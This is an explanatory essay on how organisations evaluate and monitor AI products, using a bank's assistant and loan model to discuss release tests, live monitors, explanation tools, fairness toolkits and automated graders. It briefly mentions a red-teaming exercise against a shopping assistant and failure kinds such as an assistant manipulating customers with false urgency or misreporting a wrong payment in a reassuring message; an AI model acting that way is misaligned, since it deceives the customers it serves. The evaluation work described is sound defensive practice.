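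A single pass mark is a poor standard for safety because it treats all failures alike. If the bank's assistant fails two of 40 safety tests, it scores 95% and meets the target, even if one of the failures was giving out another customer's address. The bank needs a short list of tests that the assistant must pass before release.

It could not apply that rule to every test, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose that a sound version of the assistant has a 2% chance of failing each of 133 tests. The chance that it fails at least one is

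1 − 0.98¹³³ ≈ 93%

so the rule would hold nearly every release. With ten tests that a sound version fails only once in 1,000 attempts, the chance is about 1%.

Running all these tests could also take about half an hour if the program requested the 133 replies one at a time, since the marketing assistant's target allowed up to 15 seconds for nearly all replies. That is fine for a release review but too slow for someone editing a prompt, who could run 20 of the tests in about five minutes and the rest later.

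Live monitoring is the only one of the four that can stop a harmful reply from reaching a customer. If the monitor acts on its own, it has to be fast and accurate, because nobody checks its decision first. Even with the 0.7% false-positive rate of Kramár and colleagues' probe, the bank would interrupt about 350 harmless conversations a day. A monitor that only flags conversations for a reviewer can be less accurate, and a report about a misquoted fee can often wait until the next morning.

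In an audit, specialists look back over weeks of conversations for problems that the other checks missed. A long list of possible faults, which was useless to Facebook's developers, can be useful to people whose job is to work through it. For example, Google shows the overnight results of some less accurate code checks to dedicated clean-up teams. An audit can also find problems that began even though the deploying team changed nothing, such as customers starting to ask the bank's assistant for investment advice.

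### Where the comparison with program code breaks down

A fault in new code usually has a known author, who can often fix it by changing a few lines, but bad behaviour in an AI product may have no obvious author or fix. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people between February and May 2025 about how they evaluated products built on language models. Most of them used models supplied by other companies. They could collect evaluation results but had trouble using them to improve their products, because they could not tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the model or the retrieval system, which finds documents for the model to use. Even a well-timed report does little good if the person who receives it does not know what to change.

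A central team can make its reports more useful by having the tool change one part of the system at a time. Suppose the bank's assistant misquotes an overdraft fee. The tool could ask the question again with the correct page from the price list included in the prompt. If the assistant then gets the fee right, the retrieval system probably failed to find the page. If it still gets the fee wrong, the tool could try the previous prompt, then the previous version of the model. It would have to repeat each attempt several times, since one correct answer might be luck. After making a repair, the team should rerun its other tests, because the change can make other answers wrong.

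A supplier's model update can change how the assistant behaves overnight, even though nobody on the deploying team has changed anything. The tool then has no code review to comment on, and nobody is already thinking about the problem. The central team has to run the tests when the new model arrives and decide in advance who will get the results.

Many teams also have no automated tests to build on. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft in which teams devoted 76.6% of their effort to manual testing and only 36.3% had proper ways of evaluating their systems. Practitioners often rely on "vibe checks", in which they try some prompts and judge the answers informally. The researchers consider these checks a reasonable response to unpredictable models and want to support them. A central team could start by giving the program where people try their prompts a button that runs a few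 safety tests on the current draft.

Google's 10% limit is also too strict for rare, severe harms. A flag is worth reading if

probability that the problem is real × loss that reading it would prevent > cost of reading it

Suppose the bank pays $2 to have someone read each flag. If catching a misquoted fee saves $20, at least one flag in ten has to be right to cover the cost of reading them. If catching the exposure of a customer's details saves $5,000, one in 2,500 is enough.

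Facebook treats security faults separately for much this reason. Its tool Zoncolan looks for places where an attacker could get at private data or take control of an account, and the company accepts more false alarms from it than it would for ordinary crashes. Findings from the most reliable checks appear as comments on an engineer's change. Less certain findings go to a security engineer on duty, who can block the change. The rest go on a list covering the whole code, which security engineers search when they review a project. In one six-month period, Facebook stopped 211 severe problems while engineers were making changes and found another 122, more than a third of the total, through the list. Security specialists used this list, whereas developers had ignored Infer's nightly one. Google similarly notes that reviewers may tolerate many more false alarms from checks for critical security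 problems.

The action rate can also mislead when harms are severe. If a team ignores correct warnings about a data leak, each warning counts as an effective false positive, and a rule like Google's could lead the central team to turn off a check that works. Facebook reported that people acted on about 80% of Zoncolan's findings, but it also counted the faults that Zoncolan should have caught but missed. It looked for these in security reviews, serious incidents and reports from outside researchers, and by 2019 it knew of about 11.

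New kinds of Zoncolan check start on the specialists' list. The specialists tell the tool's makers about false alarms, and the makers improve the check and may then let it report during code review. By 2019 about a third of the kinds of check had moved to code review. A central team could introduce an AI monitor in the same way, running it first in a monthly audit and letting it interrupt customers' conversations only after specialists have found out how often it is wrong.

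## Giving teams explanations of a model that they can use

The practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed often had test results but could not tell what to change. An interpretability tool should help by showing which inputs or internal patterns led to an answer. But a central team can easily choose one because it is free and popular, and leave the deploying team to find a use for it. It is better to ask first what decision someone will make after reading the explanation.

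### Four decisions about one model

Suppose the banking group also has a model that estimates each loan applicant's risk of default, and the bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 25%. An engineer, a release manager, a branch clerk and a compliance officer may all ask for "an explanation" of this model, but they need different things.

| Decision | Who makes it | What helps |
|---|---|---|
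| What to repair | Engineer | Individual cases the model got wrong, and a comparison with the previous version |
| Whether to release | Manager or risk officer | The features the model relies on overall, and its results on cases with known answers |
| What to tell a refused customer | Branch clerk | A realistic change that would have led to approval |
| Whether the model meets the law | Compliance officer | A written account of what each feature means and why the bank may use it |

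*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) found needs much like these in interviews with 22 practitioners from 20 companies. At one bank, staff who sold loans wanted explanations they could act on, especially to help them turn a refusal into an approval. Doctors wanted to know what they could change about a patient. In heavily regulated industries, some data scientists and auditors documented the features before anyone built the model. *Seven challenges for harmonizing explainability requirements* (Chen and Storchan, 2021) argued that financial firms should choose explanation methods separately for each business use, because overseeing a model, serving customers and complying with regulations have different requirements.

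### What SHAP and LIME calculate

SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods of feature attribution, which scores how much each feature of an input contributed to a prediction. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and calculates how much each fact about the applicant raises or lowers the prediction. Suppose the loan model uses only income and missed payments, and an applicant has a low income and several missed payments.

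| Facts about the applicant that the model receives | Predicted risk |
|---|---:|
| None | 10% |
| Low income only | 16% |
| Missed payments only | 22% |
| Both | 40% |

Where a fact is missing, SHAP fills in values from other applicants and averages the predictions. Adding the low income first raises the risk by 6 points, from 10% to 16%. Adding it after the missed payments raises the risk by 18 points, from 22% to 40%. SHAP averages over the possible orders:

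income = (6 + 18) / 2 = 12 points

missed payments = (12 + 24) / 2 = 18 points

The two shares add up to 30 percentage points, the difference between the average applicant's 10% and this applicant's 40%. Ten features have 1,024 possible combinations, so the software often estimates the shares or takes shortcuts.

With a typical income, the applicant's risk would be about 22%, and the bank would approve her. But a clerk could easily subtract the 12 points that the chart gives income and tell her that her risk would be 28%, still too high for a loan. The SHAP values are correct, but low income and missed payments together add 12 points more than the sum of what each adds alone. SHAP splits those extra points evenly between the two, while a typical income would remove all of them. The clerk needs a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would reverse the decision.

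A central team can check how much this sort of interaction matters. *InstaSHAP* (2025) recommends training a generalised additive model (GAM) on the same data. A GAM calculates a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up. If it is as accurate as the original model, people can generally trust SHAP's explanations for that data. The bank could then consider using the GAM itself, which is easier to read. If the GAM is much less accurate, SHAP is probably leaving out something important. The gap in accuracy is usually very large for images and text.

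LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The formula's weights are the explanation. Because LIME chooses the copies at random, two runs can produce different explanations of the same decision. One of the finance specialists Hong and colleagues interviewed called LIME "highly volatile". The same specialist got consistent results from SHAP but still regarded them as estimates.

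For text, both methods remove or replace words and measure how the prediction changes. This suits a model that sorts complaints into categories much better than it suits a chatbot, because a 300-word reply is not a single number to explain, and every altered prompt means running a large model again. Practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) found the usual methods infeasible on large language models. Asking the chatbot for its reasons takes almost no effort, but the answer is more generated text and may not describe how the model arrived at the first reply.

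### How people read the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists could use such tools to find faults. They first observed 11 people at a large technology company, giving each a model that predicted from 1994 census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Six people used a GAM with its built-in charts, and five used SHAP with a different kind of model. The researchers had set up six problems common in this work. For example, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the charts at that age.

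Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Only four people questioned the spike at 38. Another saw it, could not explain it and concluded that it "makes sense". Participants still rated their understanding of the charts 5.6 out of 7 on average. Some trusted the tools because they were public and widely used.

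Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw the real charts. The others saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. This second group had less confidence in the model, but they found the explanations just as reasonable, voiced suspicions no more often and were just as willing to deploy the model. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model as more ready than not, and fewer than 6% could accurately say what the scores on any of the charts represented.

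The tool made some difference. People using the GAM read their charts more accurately than people using SHAP, and the more readable model predicted income about as well as the other. The survey is an imperfect guide to real work because participants spent only about 44 minutes on an unfamiliar dataset that they could not explore, and they faced no consequences for approving a faulty model. People may check a model more carefully when they are accountable for it.

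Reading explanations carefully may also help only a little. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a 2019 experiment that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a model's predictions were correct.

People have had years to get used to the charts since these studies, but the misreading has persisted, at least among people without technical training. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people four kinds of explanation of models that estimated a patient's risk of a disease. Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it could settle and one that it could not.

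One kind of explanation was a chart of which medical measurements most affected the model's results overall. About 68% of participants correctly judged the statement about overall importance, but fewer than 39% recognised that the chart did not show how much a measurement had affected a particular patient's result. Those who made this mistake were more confident than those who avoided it. A bank could have the same problem if a chart made for the release manager reached a branch clerk, who would naturally assume that the model's most important feature was the reason a particular customer was refused.

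Specialists have become warier of explanation methods. In *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023), a study based on 42 interviews, only one practitioner reported using them on a live product to make it more trustworthy. Some others distrusted the explanations because these did not always make sense, and one chose a simpler model for a regulated application instead. Between December 2023 and September 2024, Dhaini and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists in explaining language software, and 11 said the methods they used were not good enough for their purposes. The interviewees had an interest in the methods, and most of the 94 specialists the researchers approached did not take part.

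### What makers expect and what users want

The makers of an explanation tool may not be able to guess what will persuade its users. In *What is Interpretable?*, Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018) built a model that predicted whether patients with heart failure would die within a year. They showed 14 doctors various combinations of evidence about the model, such as its accuracy, simplified versions of its reasoning and its predictions for individual patients, and asked how confident the doctors were in it. They also asked 30 computer scientists to estimate how confident an average doctor would be.

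The computer scientists expected doctors to be most confident after seeing everything except a description of how the researchers had built the model, but doctors were more confident after seeing any of four other combinations. Doctors responded more strongly to a feature that let them change a patient's details and see how the risk changed than to learning whether the patient had survived. The computer scientists had expected the reverse. Doctors were also less confident after seeing the longest set of general evidence than after seeing some shorter sets. The sample was small, and Lahav and colleagues said they needed more participants to reach statistical significance.

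Confidence is also dangerous to aim for. Kaur and colleagues' participants were confident even though they missed most of the planted problems, and a central team that adjusted its tool until doctors trusted it might make errors harder to see. The study is stronger evidence for involving users in the design than for any particular display.

Many teams have since started making their own explanations for different readers. Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. Data scientists sometimes used SHAP or LIME with technical and legal colleagues but had no standard method for end users. One built dashboards for particular audiences, and another showed business customers what would happen if they changed an input. Ten of the 14 practitioners had difficulty communicating with nontechnical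 people.

Some users would like to ask questions. In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), 24 of 26 practitioners in healthcare and policy wanted explanations in the form of a conversation. Language models have made such conversations much easier to build. The bank's clerk, for example, could ask what would happen if the applicant's income were higher. The software should answer by running the loan model again with the new income, because a language model given only the SHAP chart might make the same mistake as the clerk and answer 28%.

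These interviews show that teams find the standard explanations inadequate and spend time replacing them, but not that customised explanations lead to better decisions. A central team can save much of that time by supplying separate displays for the engineer and the clerk, but it still has to test whether each of them reads their display correctly.

### Tools that read a model's internal states

Feature attribution relates a model's outputs to its inputs without looking at what happens inside it. Other tools look at the model's internal activations. A single activation is usually hard to interpret because it helps represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller program that is meant to rewrite the activations in more meaningful terms.

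It takes the list of activations for one token, **x**, and converts it into a much longer list of feature values, **f**, nearly all of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from the few that are not. Training reduces two penalties at once:

loss = (difference between **x** and the rebuilt version)² + λ × (sum of the feature values)

The first penalty discourages the program from losing information, the second discourages it from using many features at a time, and λ sets the balance between them. After training, researchers read the passages that produce the highest values for each feature and use them to label it. If a feature is high only on street names and postcodes, they might label it "postal address". The labels are guesses, and this feature might miss addresses written in an unusual way.

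Sparse autoencoders seem well suited to safety work because they are meant to produce a readable list of what a model is representing. In 2025, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reported disappointing results from using them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that differed from those in the training data. An ordinary probe, trained directly on the model's activations, did almost perfectly. A probe limited to one sparse-autoencoder feature did badly even on its training data. With about 20 features, a probe did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. Training sparse autoencoders specially on chat data closed only about half the gap.

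The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it did not consider them useless. They had helped it find misleading patterns in its datasets. That is a job for specialists preparing a detector, so a central team may get more from a sparse autoencoder than the deploying team would. (Google's live detectors for Gemini are ordinary probes.)

In *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability technology, reported a more successful use. It worked with Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, to detect personal information in users' messages to Rakuten's AI products. Because of privacy restrictions, the developers trained their detectors on made-up messages and tested them on real ones. According to Goodfire, probes that used sparse-autoencoder features handled the move from made-up to real messages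 better than ordinary probes did. It also claimed that they matched GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model that could do the same job by reading each message, at about a fifteenth of the cost.

These are a supplier's claims about its own product, and they conflict with Google DeepMind's results on how well a probe handles data unlike its training data. The tasks and models were different, so both results could be right. A team considering a sparse autoencoder should also train an ordinary probe, which takes little extra work, and compare the two on a few hundred of its own real messages.

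### Does the team need an explanation?

Rakuten's problem did not require anyone to understand the model. A program that removes personal information has to detect whether a message contains any and locate it. Sparse autoencoders were a way to build a better detector, and the product could work without showing anyone a feature label.

A central team can find out whether people need an explanation or only a detector by asking what they would do differently if the explanation changed. Suppose a bank's monitor flags a conversation in which the assistant gave out a customer's address. The reviewer will read the conversation and contact the customer whether the tool attributes the disclosure to a feature labelled "postal address" or one labelled "account details", so she only needs a detector that highlights the right sentence. The engineer who has to stop it happening again may need an explanation,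 because the repair could be different if the assistant had confused two customers with the same name. An applicant who is refused a loan also needs an explanation, and in many countries has a legal right to one.

Detectors are also easier to check. The bank can compare a detector's flags with conversations that people have labelled, and calculate its recall and false-positive rate. Explanations usually have no list of right answers to compare against, which Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees named as one of the main difficulties in judging them. If a team would be equally happy with a detector, the central team should build one.

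### A comprehension test before release

If a team does need explanations, the central team can test them by mixing in wrong ones, as Kaur and colleagues did. The test takes about an hour per participant and doesn't require live customers.

For the loan model, the central team might recruit 20 branch clerks, since they will use the tool, and give each one 12 past applications with the model's decisions. Six come with the correct explanation and six with a wrong one, in random order. The clerk says what he would tell the customer and whether anything about the explanation looks wrong. The team then calculates two rates:

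detection rate = wrong explanations questioned / wrong explanations shown

false-alarm rate = correct explanations questioned / correct explanations shown

Both rates matter, because a clerk who questions everything will have a perfect detection rate. If clerks question 60% of the wrong explanations and 55% of the correct ones, they can barely tell the two apart. A reasonable standard is to pass a clerk who questions at least four of the six wrong explanations and no more than one of the correct ones. Someone who decided by tossing a coin would pass about 4% of the time. The central team should choose the standard, and the share of clerks who must meet it, before seeing any results.

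A careful reader must be able to catch the errors. For example, the team could use a chart that attributes a refusal to missed payments when the person has never missed one. It could also swap the most and least important features in a chart, as long as the result is absurd. If the team only changes a 12 to a 14, nobody could notice, and the team would learn nothing about the clerks.

Clerks should also judge two statements about each application, an idea taken from Xuan and colleagues. The explanation should show whether one is true ("missed payments raised this applicant's risk more than income did") but not whether the other is ("with a typical income, her risk would be 28%"). Clerks can answer "true", "false" or "the explanation does not show this". The second statement catches people who read the chart well but expect too much of it.

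People look harder for errors when they know they are being tested, so they will probably do better in the test than at work. The central team can reduce this effect by including fewer wrong explanations, perhaps two in 12, but it will then need more participants. It should also give clerks some applications with no explanation. If their answers to customers are just as good without one, the tool is not helping.

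The test does not show whether the tool describes the model correctly, because no clerk could detect an explanation that is clear and plausible but false. The central team has to check this separately, for example by changing the feature that the tool identifies as most important and seeing whether the model's prediction changes as expected.

### Why training the users is not enough

If a tool fails the test, the central team may say that its users need training, and training can help. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the faulty model. But this is only a correlation, and experience takes years to acquire.

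The same study gives reason to doubt short courses. Every participant had access to a tutorial that explained the charts, but very few could describe them. A good teacher with a whole afternoon would probably do better than a tutorial, but even some participants with years of experience saw nothing wrong with the nonsensical charts.

In Xuan and colleagues' study, people who were better at judging what the explanations showed were no better at recognising what those explanations left out. A course that teaches clerks to read a SHAP chart might therefore leave them just as likely to tell a customer that her risk would be 28%. Clerks would need to learn the chart's limits separately and remember them while a customer waits.

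Changing the display is often easier than training people to read it. Google ended the complaints about one of its code checks by rewriting the message, without training any engineers. The bank could replace the clerk's SHAP chart with a sentence that new clerks could use on their first day, such as "With a typical income, this application would have been approved." It would first need to run the model to check that the sentence is true.

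Some training will still be necessary, particularly for engineers, who need the more complicated displays. The central team can find out whether the training works by giving the comprehension test to two randomly chosen groups, one before training and the other after it. If the trained group still misses most of the wrong explanations, the team should redesign the display.

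## Adapting shared evaluations to a particular application

A central team can give clerks and engineers different displays without losing much. Tailoring an evaluation has a bigger drawback, because an organisation can compare two products only if it has run the same tests on both. But most of a shared test may be irrelevant to a given product.

Suppose the banking group has 2,000 test prompts that each of its chatbots must answer before release. The customer-service assistant fails 40 of them, so it passes 98%. Most of the prompts ask for things like weapon designs or medical advice. Only 60 resemble what the bank's customers ask about, such as fees, lost cards and other people's accounts. The assistant fails six of those 60, so it passes 90% of the prompts that matter to the bank, and its failure rate on them is five times its overall rate.

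### Why the same model fails differently in different products

Two products that run on the same model can fail in different ways, partly because different people use them. Test writers tend to write clear, complete questions, whereas a customer who has just lost a bank card may type half a sentence in capitals. Some customers will write in Polish or Urdu, and a test in English gives little evidence about the answers they will get.

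Developers also give the model standing instructions and connect it to other software. If the bank instructs its assistant never to leave a question unanswered, the assistant may guess at a fee it should have looked up. If the assistant can make payments, it may send money to the wrong account and then write a polite, accurate-sounding message about it, and an evaluation that scores only the message will miss the error.

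Even what counts as a failure depends on the product. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) studied shopping assistants, where a good answer depends on an item's category, condition and price, and on the marketplace's rules. They listed eight kinds of failure. Five, including bias and privacy, came from research on AI systems in general. Two came from work on online shopping and on assistants that carry out tasks: manipulating the customer, for example with false urgency, and ignoring a limit the customer set, such as a budget. They added the eighth, overconfidence, because an assistant that wrongly assures a shopper that a charger will power their laptop may make the shopper less likely to check.

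### What people did with fairness toolkits

Fairness toolkits provide the longest record of what happens when people apply general tests to particular products. These software libraries compare a model's results between groups and offer ways to reduce the differences. IBM, Microsoft and Google each publish one. *RAI Guidelines* (Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues, 2024) noted that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, listed 613 toolkits for the broader field of responsible AI on its website.

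*Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* (Lee and Singh, 2021) compares what the toolkits could do with what people in industry needed. Practitioners found the toolkits hard to learn and got little guidance on which metric to choose. Thirunahari's class slides about the study, *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, also list poor documentation and trouble connecting the toolkits to other software.

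Better documentation would not have solved everything. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), led by Wesley Deng, describes 11 practitioners who thought aloud as they used toolkits. Some copied the toolkits' example code, and some changed their problem to one a toolkit could handle.

Changing a problem to fit an evaluation toolkit can be worse than giving up on the toolkit. Suppose a lender's model sets each applicant's interest rate, but the toolkit handles only yes-or-no decisions. An engineer might instead test whether the model would approve each applicant. The code would run and produce a reassuring number even if the model approved everyone but charged one group twice the interest rate. Copying example code carries a similar risk, because it may compare groups that made sense for the example's data but not for the lender's.

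*Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) examined whether toolkits help developers think about harms that the metrics don't cover. Some harms don't come from a model's outputs, such as collecting sensitive records that the company had no good reason to hold. The researchers didn't ask about fairness at the start of their interviews, to avoid prompting people to think of it. According to a summary by Constantinides and colleagues, experienced developers often went beyond what the toolkits offered, while less experienced ones typically used only a few of the metrics and methods. This is awkward for a central team because the developers who most need a toolkit's help are probably the most likely to treat its few familiar metrics as the whole job.

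The choice of metric can decide the result. Imagine that a loan model has assessed 100 applicants from each of two groups, and that the bank somehow knows who would repay:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Approved and would repay | 72 | 45 |
| Approved and would not repay | 4 | 10 |
| Share of all applicants approved | 76% | 55% |
| Share of good payers approved | 90% | 90% |
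| Share of approved applicants who would repay | 95% | 82% |

This model is fair in the sense that good payers have the same chance of approval in both groups, but not in the sense of approving the same share of each group, since those shares differ by 21 percentage points. When groups repay at different rates, making one of these comparisons more equal usually makes another less equal.

Someone who runs every metric in a toolkit will probably find one that makes the model look good. They could report it without being dishonest, because they have to choose a metric and the toolkit gives them little reason to prefer another. The deploying team should write down which metric it will use, and why, before it runs any of them. A lender also needs to involve a lawyer in the choice.

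### Rewriting a checklist

Checklists raise the same problem. Practitioners who worked with Michael Madaio and colleagues on a fairness checklist in 2020 thought it could turn scattered efforts into a routine and strengthen the position of individuals pushing for fairness. They thought this would happen only if the checklist suited the way their teams already worked and the organisation's culture supported it. The researchers offered their checklist as an example for teams to customise. In 2024 they reported on teams that were rewriting its items, and found that the rewriting created new work.

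The instruction "Consider who might be harmed" is quick to read and hard to fail. To turn it into a specific test for a bank's AI assistant, such as "check that one holder of a joint account cannot see the other's private account", someone has to know how the bank's accounts work and what the assistant can look up.

Constantinides and colleagues tried to save teams some of the effort. They condensed 17 research papers into 22 guidelines, checked them against international standards and the EU's AI Act, gave each an example, and assigned it to particular jobs and project stages. In interviews, 14 people at a large technology company found the guidelines usable, but this doesn't show that they are effective. Sorting guidelines by job also adapts them only partly to an application, since an engineer at a bank and an engineer at a hospital would get the same ones.

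### How standards change as people read outputs

A fairness metric at least has a formula, but to evaluate a chatbot, people first have to decide what counts as a bad answer, and they may not know until they have read some of its answers.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this while testing EvalGen, a program that helps people build automated graders. A language model suggests criteria, which the user can edit. The model then writes several possible checks for each criterion, some as code and some as instructions to another language model. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

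Nine practitioners used EvalGen to evaluate the output of a model that had picked out well-known people, companies and other named things from 100 tweets. Five changed their criteria as they went along, sometimes adding one after seeing a new kind of mistake and sometimes reinterpreting one they already had. Two, for example, first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to accept outputs that were mostly proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," another participant said. One participant who had chosen criteria before grading anything thought EvalGen should make everyone read at least 20 examples first.

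The participants had volunteered in response to a Twitter post about this problem, and they had at most 40 minutes with an unfamiliar task. Their criteria might have settled with a few more hours, though Shankar and colleagues doubt it because people were adjusting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a new model or prompt would produce different outputs.

Adding a criterion affects safety very differently from relaxing one. A reviewer at the bank who notices that the assistant never mentions the deadline for disputing a payment has found a fault that nobody had thought of. But if a reviewer reads 50 slightly wrong fees and decides that a fee within £1 is close enough, they have lowered the standard to fit the product. Because both changes feel like learning, the central team can ask people to record each change and the reason for it, and have someone who has not read the outputs approve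 any change that makes the test easier. After a change, people also have to regrade the earlier outputs, or those marks will still follow the old rule.

The study also gives reasons to be careful with automated graders. On a seven-point scale, practitioners rated their agreement that EvalGen's checks matched their own marks from 1 to 6, with an average just under 4. In a separate test, the researchers compared the checks EvalGen selected with their own grades for every output. On summaries of medical calls, the checks caught only a third of the bad outputs and wrongly failed 10% of the good ones. On product descriptions, they caught 73% of the bad outputs but wrongly failed 39% of the good ones.

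These results come from old models, and newer ones would probably do better, but they would not remove every disagreement. All nine participants had a rule against hashtags. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave Nike out, and another wanted it to list Nike without the hash sign. Neither had spelled out the rule, so EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hash sign and suited only the second participant.

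### Dividing the work between people, programs and firms

A central team that can't write tests for every product may want a language model to write them, and perhaps to judge the results. Park and colleagues tested both kinds of help. In February 2026, 71 students in a university course tried to make a shopping assistant misbehave. Each spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes with three AI helpers, in varying order. One helper suggested attacks, another pointed out possible failures in the assistant's replies, and the third drafted a report.

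The students judged that 11 of their 248 attacks without help had succeeded, as had 51 of their 310 attacks with help. The average student tried 2.5 different strategies without help and 3.3 with it. The group as a whole had used every strategy on the researchers' list even without help, so the suggestions mostly spread known ideas to more people. Six students said the suggestions had narrowed their thinking. One noticed that their own prompts had started to resemble the AI's.

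The rise in successful attacks is hard to interpret because the students judged their own attacks and one helper suggested verdicts. That helper flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 exchanges, and in 264 of these the student's report gave the same category of failure. Yet the students counted only 51 attacks as successful, so they must have kept the helper's label on more than 200 exchanges that they did not count as successes. They also submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged. Many students were evidently approving text without much thought, as one of them more or less admitted.

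The results suggest using AI more freely to propose tests than to judge them, though a bank's staff might be more careful than students, who have little reason to question an AI's verdicts in a 12-minute exercise. If the AI does judge tests, people should record their own verdicts before seeing its verdicts.

The researchers also showed the students' results to four practitioners who evaluate AI in online commerce. The practitioners disagreed about where to begin. One looked at the most severe failures, another at the most common kind, and another at privacy, fairness and policy violations, which her team would escalate however rare they were. They wanted to know what the students had tested without finding a fault, and whether they could repeat an attack after a repair. They also wanted evidence about the helpers, such as when the attack strategies were last updated. One described the new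 job as managing "the red teaming agents" rather than carrying out the attacks.

Companies can also divide this work between them. In 2025, Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot paired organisations that had deployed AI applications with specialist testing firms. A testing firm knows how such applications usually fail and how to measure those failures, while a bank knows that misquoting an overdraft fee is an annoyance but misquoting a mortgage rate could lead to someone losing their house. The bank would still have to set aside staff to explain this to the testing firm, which would otherwise tend to run the tests it already has.

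### Building the bank's evaluation

The bank should list the harms its assistant could cause before looking at the available tests. An engineer, a lawyer and the people who handle complaints could probably come up with a dozen in an afternoon, such as quoting the wrong fee, revealing another customer's balance, moving money without confirmation, and telling a fraud victim to wait. For each harm, they should write down who would suffer and how badly.

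Next, two people separately go through the 2,000 shared prompts and keep the ones that could reveal a harm on the list. They should do this before seeing which prompts the assistant failed. Otherwise they may be tempted to dismiss an embarrassing prompt as irrelevant. In this example they keep 60 prompts, and the assistant fails six of them.

Sixty tests are too few to give a precise failure rate. With *n* tests and an observed failure rate *p*, a common way to calculate a 95% interval is Wilson's formula, which Park and colleagues used for their attack success rates:

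(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

For six failures in 60 tests, the interval is about 5% to 20%, so the assistant might mishandle one such request in 20 or one in five. The interval for the full 2,000 prompts is much narrower, about 1.5% to 2.7%, but it describes the failure rate across all the prompts, and the bank wanted the rate for this kind of request.

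The bank therefore needs more tests, and the best source is real use. Staff can take past conversations, complaints and corrected mistakes, remove the personal details, and write down what a correct reply would contain. They should include the languages that customers use and let the assistant work with a copy of the payment system, so that the test can catch wrong transfers as well as wrong replies. Three hundred different questions make a better test than ten questions reworded 30 times each. Cases from complaints are harder than ordinary conversations, so the bank should report their results separately from those of a random sample.

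Suppose the developers repair the assistant and it then passes 300 relevant tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a run would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

so the bank can be fairly confident that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, *n* tests without a failure put the limit at about 3/*n*. A limit of 0.1% would take 3,000 clean tests. And 1% is not tiny. If 10,000 of the bank's 50,000 daily conversations concern such matters, it would mean 100 bad answers a day.

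This reasoning works only with tests the developers have not seen. If they fix the six failures one at a time and rerun the same 60 prompts, a perfect score may show only that the system now passes those six prompts. The bank should keep the six prompts to check that the failures don't return, but measure the failure rate on new ones.

### Checking the grader and setting the threshold

Reading 300 replies takes a person a day or so, which is manageable once but not after every change, so most teams will want to automate some of the grading. Ordinary code is best for tedious, mechanical checks, such as whether a quoted fee matches the price list. A language model can judge vaguer things, such as whether the assistant took a fraud report seriously.

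Before relying on a language model as a grader, the bank should compare its verdicts with those of people. Say that two members of staff label 200 replies, including plenty of bad ones, and agree that 40 are bad. The grader flags 32 of those 40, a recall of 80%, and eight of the 160 good replies, a false-positive rate of 5%. If it later reports that 8% of a new batch of replies are bad, the bank can correct for these errors:

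true failure rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

= (8% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 4%

The grader has doubled the apparent failure rate. When failures are rare, its misses matter more than its false alarms, because staff can reread every reply it flags but it will still pass a fifth of the bad ones. With this grader, 300 tests without a confirmed failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1.25%, and the bank would need 375 to bring it back to 1%. The estimate that the grader catches 80% of bad replies is also uncertain, because it rests on only 40 of them. Staff should keep reading a sample of the replies that the grader passes.

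The bank also has to decide how many failures it will accept. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants wanted a separate tolerance for each criterion. The bank already has a short list of tests that every release must pass, so it needs a rule only for the less serious faults. The table compares two possible rules:

| Rule | Chance of passing if the true failure rate is 1% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
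|---|---:|---:|
| No failures in 300 tests | 5% | 74% |
| At most 2 failures in 600 tests | 6% | 98% |

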